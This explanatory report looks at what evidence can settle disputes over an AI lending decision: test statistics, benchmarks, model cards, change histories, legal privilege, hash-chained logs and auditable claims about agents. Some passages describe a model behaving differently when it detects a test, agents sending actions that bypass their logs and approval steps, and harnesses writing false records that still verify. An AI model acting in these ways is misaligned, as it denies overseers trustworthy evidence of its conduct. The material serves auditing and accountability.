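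Marks welcomes this flexibility, having often seen organisations become good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Before relying on a result, Marks would ask what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, what limited the results and what it did not test. This is sensible advice for a manager, but the flexibility is less convenient for a court, because two lenders could both follow the framework and test quite different things. A lender's claim that it followed NIST would therefore settle little. A court would also have little established custom to compare a lender with. In January, when NIST released an earlier draft, on automated benchmarks, it wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

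Test records can also show what the lender knew. In a hypothetical report from 20 February, the document reader misread 14 of 200 payslips that listed pay in two columns. An engineer marked the problem as a "known issue", and the lender released the system anyway. The report would be strong evidence that the lender knew of the fault, because its own staff wrote it before any dispute. A failure recorded in a file that nobody opened would show only that the lender could have known. To show that a particular manager knew, an investigator would also need evidence such as a sign-off, a ticket or an email. A report with no failures is weak evidence that the lender didn't know of a fault, since staff may have learnt of it from complaints or avoided testing for it.

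Tests measure how often a system behaves in a certain way. In the same report, the reader misread 7 per cent of two-column payslips. If the applicant's payslip has two columns, an investigator has a good reason to check it, but the rate does not show whether the reader misread this one. If the reader got the income right, the report does not help explain why the scoring model gave the application 0.61. Even if the model had correctly predicted the outcome of every loan in its test set, its reason for refusing application 4417 could still be unknown.

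Replaying application 4417 with one item changed would test this decision. But the tests that version 2.3 passed before release cannot have included that replay, because the application did not exist yet.

### What 3,000 clean tests support

Few learned systems get through thousands of cases without an error, but suppose that the document reader reads 3,000 payslips and gets every one right. It would be wrong to conclude that it never makes mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is

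(1 − p)ⁿ

By the usual convention, a failure rate remains plausible as long as this chance is at least 5 per cent. The highest plausible rate, known as the 95 per cent upper bound, is therefore the one for which the chance is exactly 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If all 3,000 tests pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A reader that misreads one payslip in a thousand would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. If the lender processes 200,000 payslips a year, a failure rate just below the bound would mean almost 200 misread payslips. The team would need three million clean tests to support a rate below one in a million. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

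The calculation rests on several assumptions, and the lender's tests could break any of them.

The tests have to be independent. Suppose the team made its 3,000 cases by photographing 300 payslips ten times each. If the reader gets either all ten photographs of a payslip right or all ten wrong, the team has only 300 independent tests, and the bound is 1 per cent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST in February 2026, illustrates the difference between repeated runs and new cases. A group of language models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. On the table questions, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their success varied more from one question to another. Repeating a table question would therefore have added less information than asking a new one.

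The test cases also have to be representative of those the system will handle. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and found that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Even a representative sample may contain few cases of the kind that matters. If 150 of the 3,000 payslips belong to freelancers, the bound for freelancers is 3/150, or 2 per cent, and if none do, the tests provide no bound for them.

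The 3/n bound holds only if the oracle, the employee or model that checks the answers, catches every failure. If the oracle misses half of the reader's errors, a clean result is compatible with twice as many errors, so the bound doubles to 6/n.

Later changes can make a good result obsolete. If the vendor replaces version 7 of the reader with version 8, the tests of version 7 no longer describe the system in use. The inputs can also change while the software stays the same, for instance when a large employer adopts a new payslip layout. NIST's 2025 outline treats evaluation results as time-bound for this reason, and adds that some AI systems keep learning after release.

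The formula assumes that future inputs arrive at random, but people adapt. If a broker discovers a payslip layout that makes the reader count a bonus twice, many of the broker's clients may start using it, and a fault too rare to appear in 3,000 tests becomes common. Developers adapt too. According to Marks, NIST's August draft warns of Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. A model can also score well because the test questions were in its training data. The American National Standards Institute reported in *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) that a new NIST programme reduces this risk by testing models on data it keeps sequestered.

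Finally, the system has to behave the same way when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen deliberately violated this assumption with diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut certain emissions while the test lasted. A language model might do something similar without anyone intending it, if the test files contain signs that they are artificial, such as an applicant called "Test Person". More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would only tighten the bound on how the model behaves under test. The lender could mix unmarked test cases in with real applications and compare the results, but that works only if the model cannot tell them apart.

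These assumptions are easier to check for a document reader with one narrow job than for a general-purpose model. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) describes a tradition of testing that aims to establish bounds or guarantees on performance. Such testing requires a deep understanding of the system, which is often lacking for general-purpose AI. Work in this tradition was among the least common in the recent AI research the paper reviewed.

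### One score from six sources

An average can hide large differences even if every assumption behind it holds. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a worked example from CatchBench. One part of that benchmark tests methods for finding over-privileged agents, whose configuration gives them capabilities that their task does not need. An example is an agent that only summarises documents but can also send emails. The benchmark has 1,187 configurations from six sources.

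It scores each method by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines two rates. Precision is the share of the method's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of the real problems that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A scanner made of five simple rules scored 0.654 over the whole collection. That figure means little without a baseline. A method that flags every capability has perfect recall, because it misses nothing, so its F1 depends only on how common the problems are. If one capability in ten is excessive, flagging everything scores 0.18, and if six in ten are, it scores 0.75. The table gives the scores of both methods by source:

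| Source of configurations | Five-rule scanner | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|
| crewai | 0.448 | 0.388 |
| n8n | 0.411 | 0.154 |
| mcp | 0.644 | 0.654 |
| injecagent | 0.961 | 0.750 |
| sweagent | 0.570 | 0.574 |
| synthetic | 0.842 | 0.763 |
| All six together | 0.654 | 0.601 |

Overall, the scanner beats the flag-everything baseline by only 0.053, and on two sources it does slightly worse. It beats the baseline by the most on the source where its own score is lowest (0.411), because problems are rare there and flagging everything works badly.

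The highest score, on the injecagent data, is the least trustworthy. The CatchBench paper reports that the capability the task needs always comes first in the list in this data, so a rule based only on position finds all 510 excessive capabilities with no false alarms. A high score on this source therefore reflects how the data was assembled, and a buyer who saw only the pooled figure would not know this.

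The sources also define the right answer differently. For three of them, language models judged which capabilities were excessive. For the sweagent data, a capability counted as excessive if the agent did not use it in one recorded run, although the agent might need it in another. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues quote NIST's August draft, which says that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". They advise anyone making a claim about an evaluation to name the version tested and compare each data source with a trivial baseline. Even then, they think the results do not show that the scanner would work in a new deployment.

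The lender's reports need the same scrutiny. If 95 per cent of past borrowers repaid, a model that predicts repayment for everyone would be 95 per cent accurate, so a reported accuracy of 95 per cent may not show that a model can identify borrowers who will default. The overall figure could also combine 97 per cent accuracy for salaried applicants with 70 per cent for freelancers.

### A test record for later use

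A dispute may begin years after the test, when the engineers have left and the software has changed. An investigator who has only the word "passed" cannot do much with it. The record needs at least the following:

- The version of every part that could affect the result, including the scoring model, the document reader, its prompt, the threshold and the testing software. Without these, the lender could end up like the team in Azarang's example, unable to say what it had tested.
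- The test cases, where they came from and how the team determined the right answers. If the lender cannot lawfully keep the original payslips, it should at least record which groups of applicants they represented and in what numbers.
- The criteria for passing, with proof that the team fixed them before it saw the results. In the CatchBench paper, Zhao and colleagues compared scores with a pass mark of 0.70 on two collections of agent runs. They planned one set of comparisons before scoring but put the other together after seeing the scores, and they call the second set exploratory for that reason. If the lender chose a pass mark of 93 per cent after its model had scored 93.4, the pass is worth very little.
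- Every run, including failed and abandoned ones. If a team tests twenty versions that each misread one payslip in a thousand, it should expect about one of them to get through 3,000 payslips without an error by luck. A record of that run alone would look like good evidence.

Keeping the system's answers as well as their marks also lets someone grade them later by a different standard. A test that others can repeat is best. For *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues fixed the version of every software component behind the CatchBench table, and a script then reproduced the output exactly in a fresh installation. This was comparatively easy because the scanner consists of fixed rules and the test runs offline in about a second. The lender could do the same for its scoring model, but probably not for a document reader that runs on another company's servers.

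Passes are weaker evidence when the file contains no failures, because an outsider cannot tell whether the team had none or deleted them. The lender's lawyers might still prefer such a file, since the report on two-column payslips could become the applicant's best evidence.

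## Documentation and change history: what the developers knew and decided

The test report on two-column payslips can show that the lender knew about a fault in its document reader, but not what anyone decided to do about it. Evidence of decisions comes mostly from what people write while they plan, approve and repair a system. Suppose that an investigator obtains this file from the lender:

| Date | Document | Content |
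|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Risk register | The reader may misread unusual payslips and cause wrong refusals. Likelihood: medium. Owner: head of credit. Measure: an employee checks doubtful readings. |
| 20 February | Test report | With prompt version 11, the reader misread 14 of 200 two-column payslips. "Known issue." |
| 24 February | Waiver | The head of credit allows release without the employee check until 30 April, because the review team is short of staff. |
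| 26 February | Change history | A coding agent rewrites the reader's prompt (version 12) with the note "handle two-column payslips". An engineer approves it 40 seconds later. |
| 1 March | System card, on the lender's website | Automated reading "may be less accurate for unusual document layouts". |
| 20 May | Incident review | Version 12 still misreads some two-column payslips. Support staff first reported this on 9 March. Recommendation: restore the employee check. |

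A risk register is a list of things that might go wrong, usually with an estimate of how likely each one is and who is responsible for it. The January entry is good evidence that the lender foresaw wrong refusals of this kind, but it doesn't reliably show how likely they were, because "medium" was somebody's guess before any test. A missing entry would be harder to interpret, since the team might not have foreseen the harm or might have preferred not to write it down.

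Requirements state what a system must do, so an investigator can check the system against them. If the lender had required the payslip reader to send any payslip it could not read confidently to an employee, a reader that guessed instead would have failed the lender's own requirement. The lender could then hardly defend the guessing as a design choice.

The waiver is the most useful document on responsibility because it names the person who accepted the risk and gives a reason and an end date. It helps the lender a little by showing that someone with authority considered the problem, but it probably hurts more, because the lender had decided in January that it needed the check and then went without it. Ojewale and colleagues note that the tools engineers use to track training runs and releases often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why. They also propose that a company record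 which of the vendor's documents it relied on when it chose a model. If the payslip reader's vendor had warned about two-column payslips, such a record would make it hard for the lender to claim it didn't know about the problem.

The February test used prompt version 11, and the file contains no test of version 12, which was meant to repair the fault, so the lender seems to have released the repair without checking that it worked. When the system refused application 4417 on 3 March, the lender knew about the original fault but, as far as the file shows, did not yet know that the repair had failed.

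### Notes made at the time and accounts written later

An investigator will usually give the first four documents more weight than the incident review. The engineer who wrote the test report had just seen the results and could not know which ones would matter in May. The team also planned to act on the report, so it had a practical reason to get the numbers right. By 20 May the lender had received a complaint, and whoever wrote the review knew which version of events would suit their employer.

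The system card also predates the refusal, but the lender wrote it for the public. Ojewale and colleagues call such documents "curated and static", because someone typically compiles them by hand from internal notes to describe a system at one release.

There is also an engineering case for early records. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft standard from NIST, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) advise organisations to start documentation before a model is largely complete. They suggest writing partial internal documents at particular milestones, which other staff can later combine into a public one. An investigator would want to see those partial documents, since they may contain doubts that the final version omits.

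Early notes can still be wrong, and later accounts can draw on more information. Only the incident review in the file establishes that the repair failed. It is fairly credible on that point because the lender had good reason to play the failure down but recorded it anyway.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Developers write several kinds of document mainly for people outside the team. A datasheet describes a dataset, including where the data came from, how the developers processed it and what it is suitable for. The name comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component. A model card covers a trained model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 while at Google. A system card describes a whole product built around a model, including its safety measures.

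These documents are good evidence of what a developer told its users, and therefore of what the users had a chance to know. If the vendor's card for the document reader excluded handwritten payslips and the lender used the reader on them anyway, the card would be evidence for the vendor and against the lender. The documents are weaker evidence that their contents are true. A datasheet may misstate the source of the training data, and an investigator can discover this only by examining the data or the records of how the team collected it.

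A public system card can be most revealing when read alongside an internal record. The warning in the lender's card is vague but true. Nine days before the lender published the card, its engineers measured a 7 per cent error rate on one layout. Together, the documents suggest that the lender had a specific figure and published a general warning. The lender could fairly reply that the figure described the old prompt, but it had no figure for the new one.

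### How much developers publish

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models and datasets. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 model repositories on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111, about 43 per cent, had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used software to search each card for words typical of each section. They found a section on training in 74.3 per cent of the cards, on limitations in 17.4 per cent and on evaluation in 15.4 per cent. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the figures for limitations and evaluation were higher, at 39 per cent and 47 per cent respectively.

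Limitations sections were not always informative. Of the limitations sections in the top 100 cards, 89.2 per cent included disclaimers, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production. The rarest section, on environmental impact, appeared in 2 per cent of cards. About 85 per cent of those sections matched text that model-building software inserts automatically, which suggests that developers were more willing to publish this information when they did not have to write it.

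*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found model cards for 498 of them. About three quarters had fields on safety, but these often contained only a broad warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests behind it or the conditions in which safeguards fail. Within this group, models with more downloads were not documented more fully. Developers had also trained many of the models on the output of other models, but rarely disclosed this in any standard way. A company that builds on one of these models may therefore be unable to tell where a fault began.

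Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, included less popular models in their study of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool that converts a repository into a machine-readable list of a model's components, data and documentation. On average, the tool could fill 19.5 per cent of the model-card part of that list. Practically every model had something in its description field, but only 211 had a description with real content rather than a placeholder. The tool may miss facts that a developer wrote in an unexpected form, so the documentation could be somewhat more complete than these figures suggest.

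Documentation of datasets is also uneven. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues found documentation for 86 per cent of the 100 most downloaded datasets on the site, but for only 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads. It also summarises a study in which Mamirov and colleagues compared 100 model cards with the technical documentation listed in Annex IV of the EU's AI Act. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information on safety and interpretability.

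Large AI companies vary even more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their main sources of training data. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the average was 40.69.

The average in 2024 was 58, but the 30 per cent drop cannot be attributed entirely to companies becoming more secretive, because the researchers had also changed the indicators, made several of them stricter and added companies. For six companies, they had to collect the information themselves. Some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but it did not do so in 2025, although it still had one of the three highest scores. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported,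 which is a serious omission for anyone who wants to rely on those tests.

AI agents have the least safety documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers the public information available on 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025, with 45 fields for each. The researchers found no information for 17 per cent of all fields and 56 per cent of the safety fields (135 of 240). Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, separate from documentation for the underlying model. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four agents.

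Both indices measure what companies publish, so a company with a low score may still have excellent internal records. An outsider needs legal powers or the company's cooperation to check. A high score does not establish that a company's disclosures are accurate.

### NIST's templates

One aim of the NIST draft is to make documents easier to compare by making them more uniform. It contains a template for datasets, with seven main fields, and one for models, with eight. Use of the draft is voluntary. NIST published it in July 2026, took comments until 16 September, and plans to submit a revised version to the bodies that write international standards.

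Each template has only one required field, which must identify the dataset or model well enough for a reader to tell whether a given copy is the one described. For models, the fields on intended use, training and evaluation are optional, and the field on governance is recommended. A lender could therefore follow the basic template with a card that identified version 2.3 but included nothing about how well it worked. Amironesei and Dunietz made the templates this flexible because they have to suit every sector. Anyone can write a stricter "profile" for a particular use, and the draft includes a more detailed default profile. Even the single required field has some value, because the team in Azarang's example, whose evaluation records did not identify the system, would not have met it.

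The draft leaves whole systems to future work. It defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes even the filters that developers often place around a language model. For application 4417, the prompt, the threshold of 0.65 and the missing employee check would all be out of scope. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that, to check whether a deployed agent is the documented one, an auditor also needs to identify the versions of its tool descriptions and controls.

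NIST's reasons are that practices for documenting systems are less mature and that it found no principled way to include some components without including them all. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, disagreed in its comments. It argued that many of the most significant risks come from interactions between components, and that several research frameworks for documenting systems already exist, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST may be right that a standard would be premature, but the lender's case supports the criticism, because even a perfect model card for version 2.3 would leave out most of what the applicant and the lender are likely to argue about.

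### Who changed what

The change history covers some of what a model card omits. In Git, the most widely used version control program, each saved change, or commit, includes the exact lines that changed, a time, a message, and the names of an author and a committer, who may be different people. The message is often the only record of why someone made the change. A message such as "Handle two-column payslips" is good evidence that the lender was trying to repair the fault.

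The author's name does not prove who made a change, because Git takes it from a setting that users can change to any name. A digital signature, or the hosting platform's record of which account uploaded the change, is better evidence of identity. In code review, a colleague reads the change before it becomes part of the product, and the platform usually keeps the discussion. If a reviewer had written "this fails when the second column lists deductions" and received no answer, the comment would be strong evidence that the lender had been warned before release.

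Authorship is less clear when an AI agent writes the change. Depending on the settings, the author field may contain the agent's name, the name of the engineer whose account it used, or the engineer's name with the agent as co-author. The field therefore cannot establish who wrote the change. The log of the agent's session, including the engineer's instructions, would be better evidence. The approval proves that someone using the engineer's account accepted the change at a certain time but, as Farrag and Saber found, it does not record what that person understood.

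The time a person took to approve a change can indicate how carefully they checked it. If the new prompt was 300 lines long, an approval after 40 seconds suggests that the engineer did not read it all, whereas 40 seconds is enough to read a two-line change. A reviewer's habits can also be evidence. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where an AI system drafts notes that doctors are supposed to review. After a series of missed follow-ups, investigators need to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with minimal edits. Investigators would have similar questions about an engineer who had approved 400 agent-written changes in a month without a single comment.

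An approval also has to cover the specific email sent. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email that an agent sends with an attachment. For one email, a separate authorization server recorded that a user had approved the recipient and the exact file, identified by its hash, four seconds before delivery. For another, the agent's log contained a confirmation from its chat interface, but the server held no matching permission. That log entry shows only that the interface recorded a confirmation under the user's account. If the server's log is complete, the second email broke the policy, whatever the user intended.

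The same problem can arise with code. Suppose an engineer approves a change, the agent then adds another commit, and the team releases both. Some platforms can cancel an approval when someone alters the change, but if the lender has not switched this on, its history might show an approval for something the engineer never saw. To prevent this, the approval record should identify the exact version the engineer reviewed.

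### Candour and liability

Many engineering teams hold "blameless" reviews after an incident. Participants describe their mistakes without fear of punishment, because the team cannot fix problems that people hide. Risk registers depend on the same honesty. But if the lender's review contained the sentence "we knew about this in February and had nobody to check the readings", the applicant's lawyer would want to use it as evidence. Internal error records became important evidence in the litigation over the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

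Companies can keep some documents confidential through legal privilege. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, and it can extend to technical experts whom the lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party prepares in anticipation of litigation. Neither makes the underlying facts secret. The lender could not make the log entry for application 4417 privileged by sending it to a lawyer.

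American courts have worked out how this applies to technical investigations mostly in data breach cases. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) reviews these cases for companies. Courts increasingly ask whether the company would have produced much the same report without a lawsuit. Capital One lost its claim to work-product protection in 2020 after a breach. The security firm Mandiant was already working for the bank, which paid for the investigation from a "business critical" budget. Target did better in 2015 by running two investigations, one to deal with the breach and one to inform its lawyers. This approach failed in a 2021 case because the lawyers' investigator had done most of the ordinary work and there was no evidence that the other investigator had done any.

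An ordinary blameless review would therefore be hard to keep privileged, since its purpose is to improve the system. The law firm Debevoise advises clients that recommendations for repairs count against privilege. This gives the lender a reason to omit the most useful line in its May review, the recommendation to restore the employee check.

Evidence suggests that companies respond to such incentives. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted who could see the findings and, increasingly, asked them not to produce a final report. The researchers concluded that these practices may make it harder for companies to learn from breaches.

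Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) reported that interviewees in the same research generally believed the benefits of preventing intrusions far outweighed the risk that a company's preventive work would produce documents for its opponents. Fear of disclosure seems to have changed what companies wrote after a breach much more than whether they took precautions before one.

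These findings concern security breaches and lawyers' instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about engineers who build AI systems. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) summarises the nearest evidence on developers, a qualitative study in which participants were selective about which ethical issues they documented. The participants may have feared lawsuits, but they may also have been short of time or thought some issues irrelevant.

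Openness can also improve behaviour. Amironesei and Dunietz observe that staff often behave differently when they expect documentation to make their decisions visible. A head of credit who expects a judge to read the waiver may write it more cautiously, but may also think harder before signing it. Recording nothing is also risky, because a lender without a risk register will struggle to prove that it considered the risks. If every internal warning were confidential, outsiders could not distinguish a company that ignored a warning from one that never received any.

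Schwarcz and colleagues propose a compromise for security breaches in which material from a company's investigation would be confidential, whether or not a lawyer supervised the investigation, but the company would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. If a similar rule applied to the lender, the team could discuss repairs freely, and the applicant would still get the logs, the test results and the dates when staff learned of the fault. The rule would be hard to apply to an admission that the lender knew the risk when it released the reader without the employee check, because the team needs to be able to discuss that decision freely and the applicant needs the admission as evidence.

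## Whether a record is complete and unaltered

The lender wrote nearly all the evidence about application 4417 and keeps it on its own computers. After a complaint, an employee could change the log entry for 3 March. A fault could also have stopped the software from writing some entries. An investigator therefore has to check the log's integrity (whether anyone has changed it since the software wrote it) and its completeness (whether it contains every event it should). Engineers can protect integrity easily and reliably. Completeness is much harder to establish, and people can easily mistake evidence of integrity for evidence of completeness.

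### How a hash chain works

The lender's log already contains a hash of the application file. Hashes can also protect the log itself, if the hash of each entry depends on the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the content of entry *i*, h_(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry, and H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain begins with a fixed starting value, h_0.

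A toy function is enough to show how this works. Let e_i be the applicant's score in hundredths, let h_0 be 5, and let H be the last two digits of 7 × h_(i−1) + e_i. Three successive applications then give this chain:

| Application | Score | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4416 | 0.80 | 7 × 5 + 80 = 115 | 15 |
| 4417 | 0.61 | 7 × 15 + 61 = 166 | 66 |
| 4418 | 0.70 | 7 × 66 + 70 = 532 | 32 |

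Suppose an employee changes 0.61 to 0.51 to make the refusal look less close. The hash of that entry should now be 56, because 7 × 15 + 51 = 156, but the log still contains 66. Anyone who recalculates the chain will see the mismatch. If the employee replaces 66 with 56, the hash for application 4418 is then wrong, and the employee has to change it from 32 to 62.

A computer can recalculate millions of hashes quickly, so an employee who can rewrite the whole log can produce a new chain, 15, 56, 62, that is just as valid as the old one. The edit can be detected only if someone outside the lender's control has kept the old final hash, 32. Engineers call this saved hash a checkpoint. The outsider needs to see the entries only if there is a dispute, and can then recalculate the chain and find that it ends in 62 instead of 32. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which cryptographers designed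 so that nobody can feasibly find a different entry with the same hash.

A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the outsider received it. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a system with regular checkpoints in which up to several hundred recent entries at a time had no checkpoint yet.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels: none, append-only (the system does not let anyone delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. A digital signature lets a third party check whose key signed an entry without relying on the system that produced it. This protection can be fast, as a tool they cite added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds while checking each of an agent's actions against a policy and writing signed, chained records.

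### What a valid chain can miss

Now suppose the software refuses application 4417 but never writes the entry. It calculates the next hash directly from 15, and 7 × 15 + 70 = 175, so the log contains the hashes 15 and 75. This chain is valid, and the outsider's checkpoint is also 75, so comparing the checkpoint with the log doesn't reveal the missing entry.

The only clue is the jump from application 4416 to 4418, which exists because the lender's website numbered the applications before the scoring software received them. If the logging software had numbered its own entries, they would be 1 and 2, with no gap. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of AI agents, uses the same idea. Components that the agents do not control number every message and tool call on the channels they monitor, so a missing entry leaves a gap, but an action on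 an unmonitored channel does not.

A chain can also lose its newest entries and remain valid, since the first two rows of the table are a correct chain without the third. Shaw showed that this can happen without any dishonesty, using a system that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead and records each decision in a hash chain. Shaw set the database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, and then crashed it. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that the system had already sent out, but every chain still verified. Shaw could detect the loss only because the program requesting the decisions had kept its own list.

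The safer setting saves each entry before the system answers, and the system refuses to answer if it cannot save the entry. In 70 runs, most of them with part of the system crashed, frozen, slowed or cut off, no decision that reached the requesting program was missing from the chain. However, the chain also contained 287 decisions that never reached the program, so an entry permitting an action does not prove that anyone carried it out.

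Saving first also slows the system. It took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision, and on a laptop one customer organisation's chain sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second. In a different prototype, Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured a drop from about 27,000 requests a second to about 242. Either reduced rate would be enough for a lender, which may decide a few thousand applications a day, but perhaps not for a busy trading system.

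*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The design protects the events it records but does not guarantee "that all events reach the recorder".

### Auditable claims

How much a missing entry matters depends on what someone is trying to prove. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues therefore start from the claim. They call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies:

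- the policy that the agent is supposed to follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

"A person approves every external email" sounds more precise than "Our agent is safe", but it still specifies no policy, period or record. In the email case described earlier, Zhao and colleagues rewrite it as a claim about every email with an attachment that the firm's agent sent to an outside address in March. Under version 3 of the firm's policy, each such email needed a person's prior approval for that recipient and that exact file. The records are the agent's log, the log of permissions on an authorization server, and the delivery log of the gateway through which all external email must pass. The new claim is narrower than the original. For instance,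 it leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

The rule has three possible verdicts. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records capture every email it covers and each of those emails complied. It is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one email broke the policy. If the violation is a missing item, such as a permission, the log that should contain it has to be complete for the relevant period. In all other cases the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

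Zhao and colleagues take the March claim through five states of the evidence, A to E:

- **A. Only the configuration.** The auditor can see that the agent is able to email any address and that the firm has set up an approval step. A configuration does not record any emails, so the claim is undecidable.
- **B. Three logs that agree.** For the email that a person approved four seconds before delivery, the logs of the agent, the server and the gateway match. This email complied, but the claim as a whole is still open until the auditor has matched every other delivery in March.
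- **C. A confirmation without a permission.** For the email with only a chat confirmation, the server's log has no permission. If that log is complete, this one email contradicts the whole March claim.
- **D. A lost log.** The agent's entry for another email names no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The permission may have existed, so the auditor cannot call this a violation. The verdict for this email is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing.
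- **E. A valid log with an email missing.** The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it verifies. It contains three external emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Until another record shows who sent it, the verdict for this email is undecidable.

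In state E, the fourth email appears only in the gateway's log. To find missing transactions, financial auditors similarly start from an outside source, such as a customer's confirmation, and check that the company's books include the transaction.

### Why one exception can outweigh thousands of entries

Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent's own log can never support the March claim. The proof compares two possible histories, which they call worlds:

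- In World 1, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with permission, and logs both. The claim is true.
- In World 2, the agent sends *a*, *b* and also *c*, which has no permission. It logs only *a* and *b*. The claim is false.

The log is the same in World 1 and World 2, but the right answer differs, as in Janssen's example of the information barrier. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, so a rule that uses only this log and is never wrong must return "undecidable".

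The length of the log makes no difference. Whenever the claim is true, another possible history with one more email, unapproved and unlogged, would produce the same log. Adding signatures, a hash chain or checkpoints does not help, because the unlogged email changes none of them. A rule that also uses the gateway's log can distinguish the two worlds, because the gateway delivered two emails in World 1 and three in World 2.

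An auditor can refute the claim with one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete log of permissions in which none covers that email. Similarly, suppose the lender claimed that an employee had reviewed every refusal in March. The entry for application 4417 says "Human action: none". The lender's own software wrote that entry and the lender had no reason to invent it, so it would refute the claim even if half the log were missing. Ten thousand entries showing a review would not prove the claim, because the log could be missing a refusal that no employee reviewed.

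The proof may set too strict a standard, because it concerns rules that never make a mistake, while auditors and judges often accept a conclusion that is only probable. A long log without violations does make the claim more likely if entries go missing rarely and at random. But such a log is not equivalent to 3,000 clean tests on a representative sample, because violations may be the events most likely to go unlogged. For example, an email that bypasses the approval step may also bypass the logging code.

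### The Hearsay study

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well outsiders can check the records of AI coding agents. The harness that runs an agent usually writes the agent's record too. The researchers call a record "hearsay", after the courtroom rule, if nothing independent of its writer supports it.

They first had language models examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and quote the relevant lines. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept only a log that the framework itself wrote, and the other thirteen did not keep even that. Models from two companies agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, and neither company's models found a framework that passed. People checked a sample of the models' other judgements, but none of these verdicts.

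The researchers then gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement the model never made. All 28 chains passed verification because the harness had hashed the false records as it wrote them.

Some records were also incomplete even though no one had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejected a few calls for other reasons. As a result, the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model were missing tool calls, with no sign that anything had been left out.

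Three language models read the records of 140 runs, in which five harnesses had each attempted fourteen coding tasks twice. The models correctly named the software fault that the agent had been working on in 91, 74 and 81 per cent of the runs, compared with 17 per cent or less when they saw only the final code. They were much worse at judging whether a record was genuine. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, the best model flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered copies, but also 42 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies.

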